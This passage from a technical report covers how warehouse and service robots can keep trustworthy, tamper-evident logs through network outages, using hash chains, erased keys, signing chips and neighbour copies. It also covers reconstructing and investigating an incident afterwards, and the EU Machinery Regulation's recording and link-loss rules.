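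Blurring faces before storage is a poor compromise because it can spoil a rerun, as video compression can, and may hide which way the worker was looking. Encryption keeps the evidence intact and limits who can see it. *Proteus* (2026) describes device logs in which personal data is encrypted with a key that changes daily, so a stolen key exposes at most one day of data and does not reveal the keys of earlier days. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only the keys for those three. The scheme relies on cooperation, because each event's key is derived from a batch key, and anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read the entire batch.

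Encryption protects the recordings from thieves, but if the operator holds the keys, a curious manager can still view them. For a warehouse, it seems reasonable to keep speeds, distances and decisions for months, but to keep images only from around triggered events and encrypt them so that they cannot be unlocked without the help of the workers' representatives or an outside investigator.

### The hash chain

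Preserving a record does not show that nobody has edited it. The checksums in the draft standard catch accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. A *cryptographic hash function* H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, the hash. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A hash chain includes the previous hash in each new one:

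h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ record_i)

The sign ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the warehouse robot's log has three entries, and after the incident somebody changes "watchdog" to "safety supervisor" in the second. The hashes below are made up and have four characters, whereas those from the common function SHA-256 have 64.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
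|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:07.20, last valid message received | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03:07.80, watchdog ordered braking | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3 | 14:03:09.80, robot stopped | 5f20 | e6b7 |

An investigator who recalculates the second hash gets 03d8, but the log contains a94b. If the forger replaces a94b with 03d8, the third hash no longer matches, because the robot calculated it from a94b. The forger therefore has to recalculate every later hash as well.

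The chain can store just the hash of an image, with the image itself kept elsewhere, as in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design. The operator can then delete old footage on schedule without breaking the chain. A hash alone doesn't protect a short fact such as a four-digit badge number, because someone could hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The robot should therefore mix a secret random number into each hash of a short fact.

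### What the chain misses

Checking the chain does not reveal entries missing from the end of the log. If the forger deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. Entries can also be lost this way by accident. When Shaw set the system's database to confirm each record before it was safely on disk, crashes destroyed seven confirmed decisions over five runs, and every chain still passed its check.

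The forger can also replace the whole log. Recalculating three hashes is no harder than calculating them the first time, and a computer can recalculate millions. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for robots, acknowledges that anyone who replaces the log and all its outside checkpoints can build a new, consistent chain. Detecting the replacement requires a signature or a copy of a hash that the forger cannot reach.

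A chain also does not protect against entries that were false from the start. If malicious software already controls the robot at 14:03, it can write a false entry such as "safety supervisor ordered braking", or leave an event out, and the chain will not show either.

### Keys that the robot erases

One remedy works without any connection. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) summarises the scheme, which Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey introduced in 1999. It uses a *message authentication code*, a tag that only somebody with the secret key can calculate for a given record. In outline:

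1. Before the robot starts work, an auditor puts a first key, K₀, on it and keeps a copy elsewhere.
2. The robot tags an entry with the current key, calculates the next key from it with a one-way function, and erases the old key.
3. An intruder who takes over later finds only the current key. Nobody can run the function backwards, so the intruder cannot make valid tags for altered older entries.
4. The auditor recreates all the keys from K₀ and checks every tag.

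Engineers call this protection of earlier entries *forward integrity*. The intruder could still delete the newest entries, so later schemes combine all the tags into one running tag that covers the whole log. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the log contains old running tags in readable form, the intruder can delete every entry after one of them and present that tag as the current one. Nitro therefore encrypts its stored tags.

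All of this works only if the robot really erases the old keys. Flash storage often writes a new value to a different place and leaves the old one readable for a while, so the keys should be kept in a security chip or in memory that the robot can reliably overwrite. An operator with full control of the robot can also copy a key before the robot erases it and rewrite the log from that point on, so the scheme protects the log much better against an outsider than against the company that owns the robot.

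### Signing hardware

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log written by the operator's own software to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. Investigators trust a flight recorder whether or not the crew is honest, because its manufacturer sealed it and an independent investigator opens it. A security chip from an outside manufacturer gives a robot part of this protection by holding a signing key that the robot's main computer cannot read.

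The chip can sign the latest hash together with a counter that only goes up. If the last signature in the log is numbered 500 and the chip's counter is at 512, twelve signatures are missing. However, the chip signs whatever hash it receives, including the hash of a false entry.

*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) puts a security chip in every robot to confirm the robot's identity and check its software, but sends the logs to a central server. The identity check doesn't protect log entries stored on the robot during an outage, so the chip would also have to sign those entries.

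### Copies on nearby robots

Robots that can still reach one another by radio can exchange their latest hashes. At 32 bytes a second from each robot, a robot in a fleet of 20 would store about 2.2 MB an hour for the other 19. If robot 23 received a hash from robot 17 at 14:03:05, any later version of robot 17's log has to produce the same hash for that time. This protects well against an intruder who controls one robot but poorly against the operator, who controls all 20.

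*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a logging scheme for devices with unreliable links. Each device sends hashes of its log entries to a trusted *notary*, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, whenever it can connect. A hash chain lets the notary detect whether anybody altered entries whose hashes were still waiting to be sent. After two devices interact, one sends the other its full log entry, and the other can later request a receipt proving that the notary received the entry's hash. The notary needs about 8 KB per device per hour to locate tampering to within a second. During an outage, robot 23 would have robot 17's entry but could not yet get the receipt.

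In *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), robots audit one another while they work. Each robot has two chips, which cost about €3 each, between its main computer and its sensors and motors. The chips certify what the sensors delivered and which commands the motors received. Other robots download the robot's log, rerun its control software with the same inputs and compare the results. A robot that does not pass enough audits in time goes into a safe mode, for instance by disconnecting its motors.

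Gandhi and colleagues tested this method in simulation and built prototype wheeled robots. The method needs no server, but a healthy robot out of radio range of the others would eventually have to stop. It also needs deterministic control software, which rules out some learned policies.

### How much history stays exposed

When the link returns, the robot can send its latest hash to an outside party, such as a customer or a time-stamping service. After this step, called *anchoring*, nobody can change the earlier entries unnoticed. Anchoring cannot show whether anyone changed them before the link came back.

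Suppose the robot anchors a hash at 14:03:00 and loses its link seven seconds later. An intruder takes over its main computer at 14:23, and the link returns at 14:33.

| Protection | What the intruder can falsify unnoticed | What an operator in control from the start can falsify unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone, anchored at 14:33 | Everything since 14:03:00 | Everything since 14:03:00 |
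| Erased keys | Entries written after 14:23 | Everything since 14:03:00, with a saved key |
| Signing chip, one signature a second | Entries after 14:23 and up to a second before | New entries, but none that the chip has already signed |
| Hashes sent to nearby robots every second | Entries after 14:23 and up to a second before | Everything since 14:03:00, by altering the other robots' copies too |

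The hash chain alone leaves the record of the whole outage, including the incident, open to tampering. The other three methods protect entries written before the intrusion, so they would preserve the evidence of the braking. Since their weaknesses differ, a robot could reasonably use a signing chip, exchange hashes with its neighbours and anchor the result when the link returns. No combination makes the entries after 14:23 trustworthy. Bindschaedler and colleagues note the same limit in their own system, since nothing guarantees that new entries are true once an intruder fully controls the computer.

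### Clocks without a time server

A hash chain fixes the order of entries but not their times. While the link works, robots regularly correct their clocks from a time server. Without it, a typical quartz clock may gain or lose 20 microseconds every second. Over an eight-hour outage, this adds up to

8 × 3,600 × 0.00002 = 0.58 seconds.

If robot 17's clock runs fast by this amount and robot 23's runs slow by the same amount, the clocks end up 1.15 seconds apart. A robot driving at 2 m/s covers 2.3 m in that time, so the two logs could show different robots entering a junction first. Two clocks on the same robot can also drift apart, so under the draft standard the robot's time is stored separately from the recorder's.

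An investigator can correct much of the clock drift afterwards. If robot 17's clock was right when the link failed and 0.58 seconds fast when the link returned eight hours later, the clock was probably about 0.22 seconds fast after three hours. This estimate assumes steady drift, but a quartz clock's rate changes with temperature, and a robot may have spent part of the outage in a cold store. The robot should therefore keep its original time stamps and log the measured error as a new entry, so that an investigator can try other corrections.

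Messages between robots also establish an order of events without a clock. If robot 23 stored a hash from robot 17 before entering the junction, everything covered by that hash happened before robot 23 entered, whatever the time stamps show. Each restart needs its own sequentially numbered entry, because a clock without a backup battery may reset to a date years in the past.

### Blockchains and plain signed logs

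A blockchain is a shared log that many computers copy and extend by agreed rules, so no single owner can rewrite it unnoticed. Researchers have therefore repeatedly proposed using blockchains for robot evidence, for example Caiazza, Cortesi and colleagues in *Black Block Recorder*. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer (2026) point out in *RODEO* that logs on a robot's disk or its maker's server are often easy to change or delete.

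Their robot collected rubbish in a university laboratory and submitted a recording of each job as proof. A local server replayed the recording in a simulator, and a public Ethereum test network registered the verdict. Validation took about a minute. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' *AuthROS* (2022), robots register hashes of their data on a private Ethereum network that runs on a cloud server. Both designs need a working connection to register anything. During an outage, the robot has to store its evidence locally, and that evidence needs the same hash chain and signatures as any other log.

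Robots could run a blockchain among themselves, and Zhang and colleagues mention a swarm of small robots that did. But if steel racks cut communication between two groups in a fleet, each group may extend the chain in its own way. Either the fleet has to discard one version later, or the smaller group has to stop adding entries. A plain signed log avoids this problem because each robot extends only its own log.

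A public blockchain is more useful after the link returns, as a place to anchor hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a cost of about $2.30 for 100,000 events with one anchor per 100 events, or roughly a fifth of a cent per anchor. At that rate, anchoring once a minute through an eight-hour shift would cost about $1.10. The local part of their recorder took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so it would add little load to a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

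They conclude that an internal audit needs only a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite, and that parties who agree on an auditor in advance may do better with a time-stamping service. A public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties have no neutral intermediary they both trust. Most warehouses could name such an intermediary in the contract before the robots are delivered.

### An intact record of something that did not happen

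A protected log proves at most that data existed at a certain point and that nobody has changed it since. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision although the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. Anyone who read those logs as a list of actions would have counted some that never took place. A robot's log can mislead in the same way if it contains the command to brake but not the wheel speed afterwards.

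An intact record does not prove that its sensor readings were correct either. If a dirty scanner mismeasures the distance to a worker, the hashes and signatures on that reading will still be valid, and even RoboRebound's chip would certify only that the scanner delivered it. To find the error, an investigator needs a measurement from a source that does not share the fault, such as a second sensor on the robot, a camera in the building or a passing robot's scanner.

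## Reconstructing what happened after the link returns

When the link returns, a robot can destroy evidence within seconds by uploading its log and deleting the local copy, correcting its clock, installing a waiting update and driving off with a new order. An investigator's first task is therefore to keep the robot off the network.

### Securing the robot and its log

The investigator photographs the scene before anyone moves the robot, because a wet floor or a smear on the scanner window may not appear in any log. Before switching the robot off, the investigator saves any data held only in its working memory, then copies the recorder's entire storage bit for bit. All further work uses this copy, and someone outside the company, such as a workers' representative, receives a hash of it.

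The next step is to check the hash chain and compare it with hashes that left the robot earlier, such as those held by nearby robots. Part of the log can still be usable after a mismatch. For example, if entry 600 fails the check but a neighbour holds a matching hash for entry 550, the first 550 entries have not changed since the neighbour received that hash.

### Putting every record on one clock

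Suppose the warehouse robot's link came back at 14:33. The fleet manager's log unexpectedly shows that an aisle sensor detected the worker and that the fleet manager sent the robot a pause command at 14:03:07.60. The command appears to have stopped the robot, which began braking at 14:03:07.80, but the two times come from different clocks.

To compare the clocks, the investigator has the robot and the fleet manager exchange two messages over a connection that blocks all other traffic.

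| Event | Robot's clock | Fleet manager's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Robot sends a request (T₁) | 14:33:10.00 | |
| Fleet manager receives it (T₂) | | 14:33:09.62 |
| Fleet manager replies (T₃) | | 14:33:09.63 |
| Robot receives the reply (T₄) | 14:33:10.05 | |

The difference between the clocks is

((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2 = (−0.38 − 0.42) / 2 = −0.40 seconds,

so the fleet manager's clock is 0.40 seconds behind the robot's. The formula assumes that both messages took equally long. They spent 0.04 seconds in transit altogether, so the error from this assumption is at most 0.02 seconds. Clock drift since the incident could add about 0.07 seconds.

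The fleet manager therefore sent the pause command at 14:03:08.00 by the robot's clock, give or take 0.09 seconds. The robot was already braking, and its log contains no sign that the command arrived. The investigator repeats the exchange with any other robot whose log matters.

### The timeline and its gaps

The investigator can now merge the records into one timeline.

| Robot's clock | Source | Entry |
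|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07.20 | Radio | Message 48,112 arrived from the fleet manager |
| 14:03:07.50 | Scanner | Person 4.2 m ahead |
| 14:03:07.70 | Watchdog | Time limit expired; stop command 9,310 |
| 14:03:07.80 | Motors | Target speed began to fall, source command 9,310; person 3.6 m ahead |
| 14:03:07.90 | Planner | Person in aisle; stop command 9,311 |
| 14:03:08.00 (± 0.09) | Fleet manager | Pause command sent |
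| 14:03:08.40 to 08.90 | Safety supervisor | Gap: entries 20,141 to 20,190 missing |
| 14:03:09.80 | Motors | Wheels stopped; person 1.6 m ahead |

The supervisor numbers its entries and writes 100 a second, so the investigator knows that 50 are missing. The motor log covers the same half-second. At 14:03:08.80 the robot was moving at 1.0 m/s and was 2.1 m from the spot where the worker had stood. The supervisor's limit at that distance was 1.1 m/s, so it did not need to intervene if the worker stood still, but it should have intervened if the worker had moved more than 10 cm closer. Raw scanner data could show whether the worker moved, if the robot stored it separately. Until then, the timeline should show the gap and label the 1.1 m/s limit as a calculation.

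### Testing the rival causes

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends *why-because analysis*, which Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed. Investigators draw a graph with the accident at the top and its causes below, including things that should have happened but did not. They test each connection by asking whether the second event would still have happened without the first.

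The paper applies the method to a fictional care robot that had lost its link. An elderly woman, Rose, falls from a chair in her kitchen, and her robot fails to call for help. The robot's log does not record the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to her smart home hub and asked aloud for help. The graph has two accidents at the top, the fall and the missing alarm, because the robot did not cause the fall. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but the bracelet also relied on the hub, so wearing it would not have helped. Even if the robot had detected the fall, it could not have raised the alarm without the hub. The investigators therefore recommend adding a backup radio and having the robot report a lost connection to an engineer instead of to Rose.

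For the warehouse robot, the timeline rules out most of the candidates:

| Possible cause of the braking | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Watchdog | The first falling motor target carries the number of its command |
| Planner reacting to the worker | Its command came 0.1 seconds after braking began |
| Safety supervisor | Its entries are complete until 14:03:08.40 and contain no override |
| Pause command | The fleet manager sent it too late, and the robot never received it |
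| Planner slowing for the junction | The junction was 10.8 m away, and stopping takes 2 m |

In the counterfactual test, the investigator should ask whether the robot would have started braking at 14:03:07.80 without the watchdog. It would not have, so the watchdog caused the braking at that moment. If the investigator asks only whether the robot would have stopped at all, the watchdog may seem not to have caused the stop, because the planner ordered one a moment later and might have stopped the robot anyway.

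If the link had held and only the planner had reacted, the brakes would have taken effect at 14:03:08.00 with the worker 3.2 m away, and the robot would have stopped 1.2 m from the worker, outside the 1.0 m minimum. If the planner had failed, the supervisor would have stopped the robot 0.8 m from the worker. The first result assumes that the planner would have made the same decision with the robot still at full speed. The investigator has to run the planner again to check this.

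### Replaying a decision

In *deterministic replay*, software starts from a stored state, receives the recorded inputs in their original order and produces the same results as before. *Traceable World State* applies this to the robot's picture of its surroundings. A numbered snapshot lists the objects, the relations between them, such as "worker in aisle 4", and the observations that support each one. An update u turns snapshot S with number r into the next one:

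S_{r+1} = F(S_r, u)

Each update carries the number of the snapshot it was based on, and the software accepts it only if that snapshot is still current. If the planner also logs the number of the snapshot it used for each decision, an investigator can reconstruct what the robot believed at the time and trace a false belief to the observation it came from.

The paper tests the method on 103 recordings of a simulated humanoid robot. The test stored 50 frames from each, about 7% of the total, and replay reproduced the final stored frame exactly every time. The software detected all 412 deliberate faults, which were altered, deleted, swapped and duplicated entries. The test used no physical robot. It also included no planner, so it covers the robot's beliefs but not its decisions. The prototype is slow because it rechecks the whole log before adding each entry. Writing 500 entries one by one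 took 52 seconds, so logging would fall behind within a minute if a robot made ten updates a second.

To replay the warehouse planner's decision, the investigator loads the snapshot from 14:03:07.90 into the same version of the planner and runs it without changes. This run should produce the logged stop command. If it does, the investigator raises the robot's speed in the snapshot from 1.9 to 2.0 m/s, as if the watchdog had not acted, and runs the planner again. If the first run produces a different output, the second is little evidence of what the planner would have done at the higher speed.

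### What prevents an exact replay

A robot runs many programs at once, and their relative timing can vary between runs. If a scanner message and a watchdog signal arrive within the same millisecond, the operating system may process either one first. The log has to record the order in which the software processed them, which may differ from the order of arrival.

Parallel timing also affects arithmetic. Computers round each result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip that splits a long sum among many processors may add the parts in a different order each time. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change a decision that was close to a threshold.

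Missing inputs are easier to prevent. A program may read the clock, draw a random number or use a camera image that the recorder dropped. If the robot did not log the value, the investigator should run the replay with every plausible value. If the planner stops in every replay, the missing value did not affect the decision to stop.

Software can also change between the incident and the investigation. Alt, Picklum and colleagues (2025), in *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs*, store a robot's complete software in a *container*, a package that includes a fixed version of every library and has a hash to identify it. Their claim that containers run identically on different computers is too optimistic for a busy robot, because a container fixes the software but not the timing or the processor. Operators should still keep a container for every version they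 use, since investigators cannot replay a planner that no longer exists.

When exact replay is impossible, an investigator can run the planner repeatedly. If it orders a stop in 98 of 100 runs, the investigator can report that count and say the planner would probably have stopped the robot.

### Checking a whole task with RobAuditor

Replay tests one decision at a time, but an auditor may want to know whether a robot carried out a whole task correctly. Alt and colleagues describe RobAuditor, a system for this purpose from a project on robots that test medicines for sterility. It works roughly as follows:

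1. The robot sends its execution traces, which include what it recognised in its camera images and what a simulation predicted for each action.
2. RobAuditor turns the traces into an account of the task, using an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of objects, actions and the relations between them.
3. A person or program asks whether a step succeeded, either during the task or afterwards.
4. RobAuditor chooses a set of *verifiers*, small programs that each check one kind of fact.
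5. Each verifier returns a yes or no, a confidence level, an explanation and possibly a recovery plan. RobAuditor combines these into one result and writes an audit trail.

Suppose the robot had to pour a liquid, and the ontology contains the rule that a container must be open before pouring. A verifier could report with 85% confidence that the step failed, explain that the cap was still on the bottle, and suggest removing it.

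This is more useful to an auditor than a raw log, because each answer refers to a stated requirement. But the verifiers use the robot's own perception. If the camera software misclassified a closed bottle as open, the verifier may repeat the error, so an independent audit would need a second camera or a person to inspect the bottle. Alt and colleagues leave the evaluation to a separate paper and give no error rates in their description of the design.

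### What the staged accidents taught investigators

The RoboTIPS project tested its recorder by staging accidents, because real ones are rare and nobody can be sure afterwards what really happened. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned the first one around the care robot in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*. The investigators, none of them researchers on the project, would have one day, the robot's log and written witness statements.

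Winfield's blog post *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* (2022) describes the pilot held that April. Five colleagues played the victim, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex, while a Pepper robot wandered about. Only the victim knew the whole scenario. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log. The witnesses were not always reliable, but the investigators used the log to work out the robot's part in the accident. In July 2022 the team repeated the exercise with one specialist in accident investigation and one in robot safety, who also succeeded, according to RoboTIPS.

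In the second scenario, in 2023, a girl had become addicted to her robotic dog, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, to avoid simulating psychological harm to a child.

The 2024 exoskeleton trial is the clearest example of a log adding to witness accounts. A worker, Paul, had argued with a colleague, ignored advice to take a break and then dropped a box on his face. His manager thought Paul had been too upset to control the suit properly. Paul said the suit had stopped responding. The log recorded a power loss, which supported Paul's account, but without the muscle-sensor data it could not show what had happened in the argument.

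The two investigators also found the log hard to read. They had no exoskeleton expert on the team and wanted software that could plot the data or play it back. They told Winfield and colleagues that they should have studied the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. A sensible compromise is for investigators to hear each witness's unprompted account first, then study the log and interview the witness again.

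Witnesses may forget details that matter after a link loss. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) interviewed 22 people online who played the neighbour in the care-robot scenario. The robot told each of them that it could not connect to the internet. When asked immediately afterwards what they remembered, several did not mention that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even after a prompt. They had seen only drawings on a screen, so people at a real accident might remember more, or less if they were busy helping a neighbour. Either way, a recorder should store what the robot says.

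These trials are encouraging but do not measure how much the log helped, because no second team investigated the same accident without one. The exoskeleton investigation was also less independent than originally planned. Its leader, Carl Macrae, did not know the scenario beforehand, but he had co-written both the plan and the project's investigation framework.

### Whether explanations help people find a fault

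In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) ran a controlled study of 70 people without robotics training. A simulated robot failed to move an object from a table to a kitchen counter for one of six reasons, such as a hidden object or a navigation fault. Participants first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with either one of four kinds of explanation or none.

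| Explanation contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| The failed action and its context | ... because the object is hidden from view |
| The failed action and the previous one | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All of these | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view |

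The researchers scored each person's improvement with a measure that penalises both missed and wrong answers. Explanations with context helped people identify the cause significantly more than no explanation or explanations that gave only the failed action. The full version worked best overall, especially for faults inside the robot that the pictures didn't show.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the context usually gave the answer. Someone who has just read that the object is hidden needs little diagnostic skill to select "object hidden" as the cause. The study shows that people can use a correct explanation, but not that they would notice a wrong one. The benefit of history is also uncertain, because the study pooled explanations that gave only history with those that also gave the cause. In the later study by Robb and colleagues, history alone made people more confident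 but no more accurate.

In a second study, with 41 participants, a neural network wrote the explanations. In tests on a simulated office, the network's ten trained versions gave the right explanation 82% of the time on average. They sometimes confused a navigation fault with an object that was out of reach. People who read explanations from the best version identified causes significantly better than people who had none. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people who read explanations written by hand, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

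### Language models that read the log

An investigator who asks a language model to summarize millions of log entries risks getting false statements. In the HEXAR tests, a single model that read all of a home robot's logs included a false statement in 28% of its answers.

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, studied one such error in detail. They had Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, write programs for a simulated robot arm and revise them after failures. In one case the gripper closed on air beside a drawer handle. The software reported that the gripper had closed, and the model concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked. It then gave up on a second task with the same drawer.

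The model wrongly declared an average of 19.5 out of 60 tasks impossible. A claim counted as false if any system in the comparison achieved at least 80% success on the task. The researchers then gave the model a log that labels every line as a robot reading, a camera observation or an inference. For a failed grasp, the log would contain a reading that the jaws had closed to 4 mm, a camera observation that nothing was between them, and an inference that the gripper had missed. This log and a stricter rule about which lessons the model could save for later reduced the average number of false claims to 8.5. The rule alone reduced it only to 16, so the labeled log probably accounts for most of the improvement.

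The labels did not make the remaining claims reliable. With the new log, the model still declared 10.5 tasks impossible on average and was wrong about four in five of them. Larger models may do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly 99% of attempts on a wider set of 80 tasks without the new log. Investigators can use such models once the link is back. But Sun and colleagues tested a model that was trying to repair its own programs, and nobody relied on its summaries to investigate an accident.

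The most dangerous mistake in a summary is describing events that the log does not contain. For the half-second gap in the warehouse record, a model might write that "the safety supervisor continued to monitor the worker as the robot slowed down". This is probably true, and it reads like the sentences around it, but no log entry supports it. A reader who sees only the summary would not know about the gap.

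One precaution is to require an entry number for every statement. A simple program can then check that the entry exists and that the times and distances match, and insert a notice wherever numbers are missing. *KITE* (2026) does something similar for video. It gives the model numbered key images instead of a long recording, which makes it easier to find the image behind a claim.

However, entry numbers cannot establish a cause. "The robot detected a person and stopped" could correctly cite the scanner entry at 14:03:07.50 and the motor entry at 14:03:09.80. It would still wrongly suggest that the robot stopped because it detected the person, when the watchdog started the braking. The investigator has to check every "because", "so" and "therefore" against the command numbers or a replay.

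Operators can measure a model's error rate before they have to rely on the model. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses RoboFail, a test set of 100 simulated and 30 real robot failures for which experts have recorded the cause. A warehouse could build its own test set by disconnecting robots on purpose in an empty aisle. The set should include some logs with missing entries, so that operators can count how often the model fills the gaps with invented events.

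### Who controls the record

After an accident, the operator usually has the robot and its recorder, the manufacturer has the software needed to read the data and replay decisions, and an injured worker has none of these. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the family in their care-robot story would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill. Even the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air and road accidents, has needed manufacturers' help to get data from the loggers in automated cars.

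The proposed team has five members: an independent leader, an independent expert on human–robot interaction, an independent expert on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the site and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The team needs the manager and the engineer for their knowledge, but both work for organisations that the findings could damage. These two should answer questions and explain the data, but they should not decide which parts of it the others may see.

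Hashes and signatures do not solve this problem, because an operator can obstruct an investigation without changing any entries. It can delay until the recorder has overwritten the images, hand over only an excerpt that suits it, or supply the log without the software needed to read it. Numbering the entries would show that some were missing from an excerpt, but not what they contained.

The simplest remedy is to agree on access in the contract for the robots, before any accident happens. The contract could require the operator to give an outside party a complete encrypted copy of the records within a day of an accident, and the manufacturer to keep every software version and provide a program that reads the log. The decryption key could be split between the operator and the workers' representatives, so that neither could read the footage alone. A second pair of key parts, held by the outside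 party and a court-appointed expert, would prevent the operator from blocking an investigation by refusing to cooperate.

Another precedent is aviation, which separates safety investigations from those that assign blame. Information collected for a safety investigation may not be used to punish people or support legal claims, which encourages witnesses to speak openly. But an injured worker who wants compensation needs evidence, so a warehouse that adopts this separation should protect witnesses' statements and still give the worker access to the robot's log.

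## Safety rules for factory, warehouse and service robots

A contract can give an investigator access to a robot's records, but only law can require every manufacturer to create them. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In the European Union, many gain legal weight as *harmonised standards*. If a manufacturer follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements that standard covers. In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, but it can use a voluntary standard as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard.

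### A failed link under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation. A Northern Ireland Assembly document notes that the regulation also applies in Northern Ireland. Annex III of the official text, published by the European Union (2026), contains the detailed safety requirements.

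The old directive required an automatic stop whenever a wireless control no longer received correct signals. Under the new regulation, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer could therefore let a robot clear a fire exit before stopping, if its risk assessment shows that this is safer. The change also makes compliance harder to judge, because an investigator now has to decide whether the robot's behaviour was hazardous rather than just check whether it stopped.

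Under a separate requirement, the loss, return or fluctuation of a network connection must not make a machine start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or fail to carry out a stop command it has already received. Its protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. The return of the link can be as dangerous as its loss. If the link returns and the fleet manager sends a queued order at 14:33 while somebody is kneeling beside the warehouse robot, the robot must not drive off. The regulation allows machines in automatic mode to restart by themselves only if this creates no hazard.

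Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically and immediately if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The regulation therefore makes a watchdog a legal requirement, but it does not set the timeout. An immediate stop could make a remotely driven legged robot fall on a staircase. Annex III separately requires machines to be stable, so the manufacturer would have to find a way to stop the robot without making it fall.

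### Whether a robot may run without its supervisor

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without constant operator involvement. Such machinery must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. Its own control system must perform the safety functions even when a remote supervisor gives the orders.

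"Where relevant", such a machine must also have a *supervisory function* that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. If the function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

Whether a robot may continue after losing its link therefore depends partly on whether it needs a supervisory function. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, describes a supervisor as a possibility. On that reading, a manufacturer could omit the function if the risk assessment showed no need for it, and the ban on operating without it would not apply.

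If a robot has the function, whether it must stop after losing contact depends on what "inactive" means. The definition refers to non-permanent surveillance, so nobody has to watch all the time. But the function must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and the robot cannot do that without a connection. The cautious reading is that losing this connection makes the function inactive and the robot must stop working. A short drive to a safe stopping place still seems defensible, because losing the connection must not itself create a hazard.

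A fleet manager sends routes and orders, which go beyond the few actions the regulation allows a supervisor, so it is not necessarily a supervisory function. A warehouse robot could lose contact with its fleet manager while a separate supervision link still works, or lose both connections because they share a radio. The robot should log the state of each connection. Otherwise, an investigator will not be able to tell whether the robot was allowed to keep moving.

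### Five years for software, one year for decisions

The European Union sets three main recording duties:

| What the machine must record | Which machines | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Those with fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |
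| Evidence of legitimate or illegitimate interventions in the software, and of changes to it or its configuration | All | No period given |

Every machine must also be able to show which safety software is installed. These duties should let an investigator find out which software versions were in use and, in many cases, who changed a setting. None specifically requires a record of when the link failed.

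A robot that works around the clock would generate about 123 GB of safety supervisor entries a year, and up to 1.5 TB of full TRACE decision records. Images from sensors like Boxi's would take up about 1,300 TB a year. The regulation does not specify whether images count as data on the decision, but most manufacturers will probably keep only the numerical data because the images need so much storage. A manufacturer that adopted TRACE's plan to summarise routine decisions after 24 hours would risk breaching the one-year rule.

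The one-year duty may not cover the warehouse robot. Its watchdog and safety supervisor follow fixed rules, which are hard to describe as self-evolving. A neural network that learns during use would fit that description better. It is less clear whether a network fits if it stops learning before sale, because the definitions in Annex III do not include "self-evolving". The manufacturer could therefore comply with the recording duties and still leave no record of whether the watchdog or the scanner stopped the robot.

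Access is also limited, because the five-year and one-year records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity after a reasoned request from a national authority. This wording should discourage managers from using the records to check workers' breaks, but it gives injured workers no right to see them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers another route for products sold after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, though this cannot include logs the robot never kept. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

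### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

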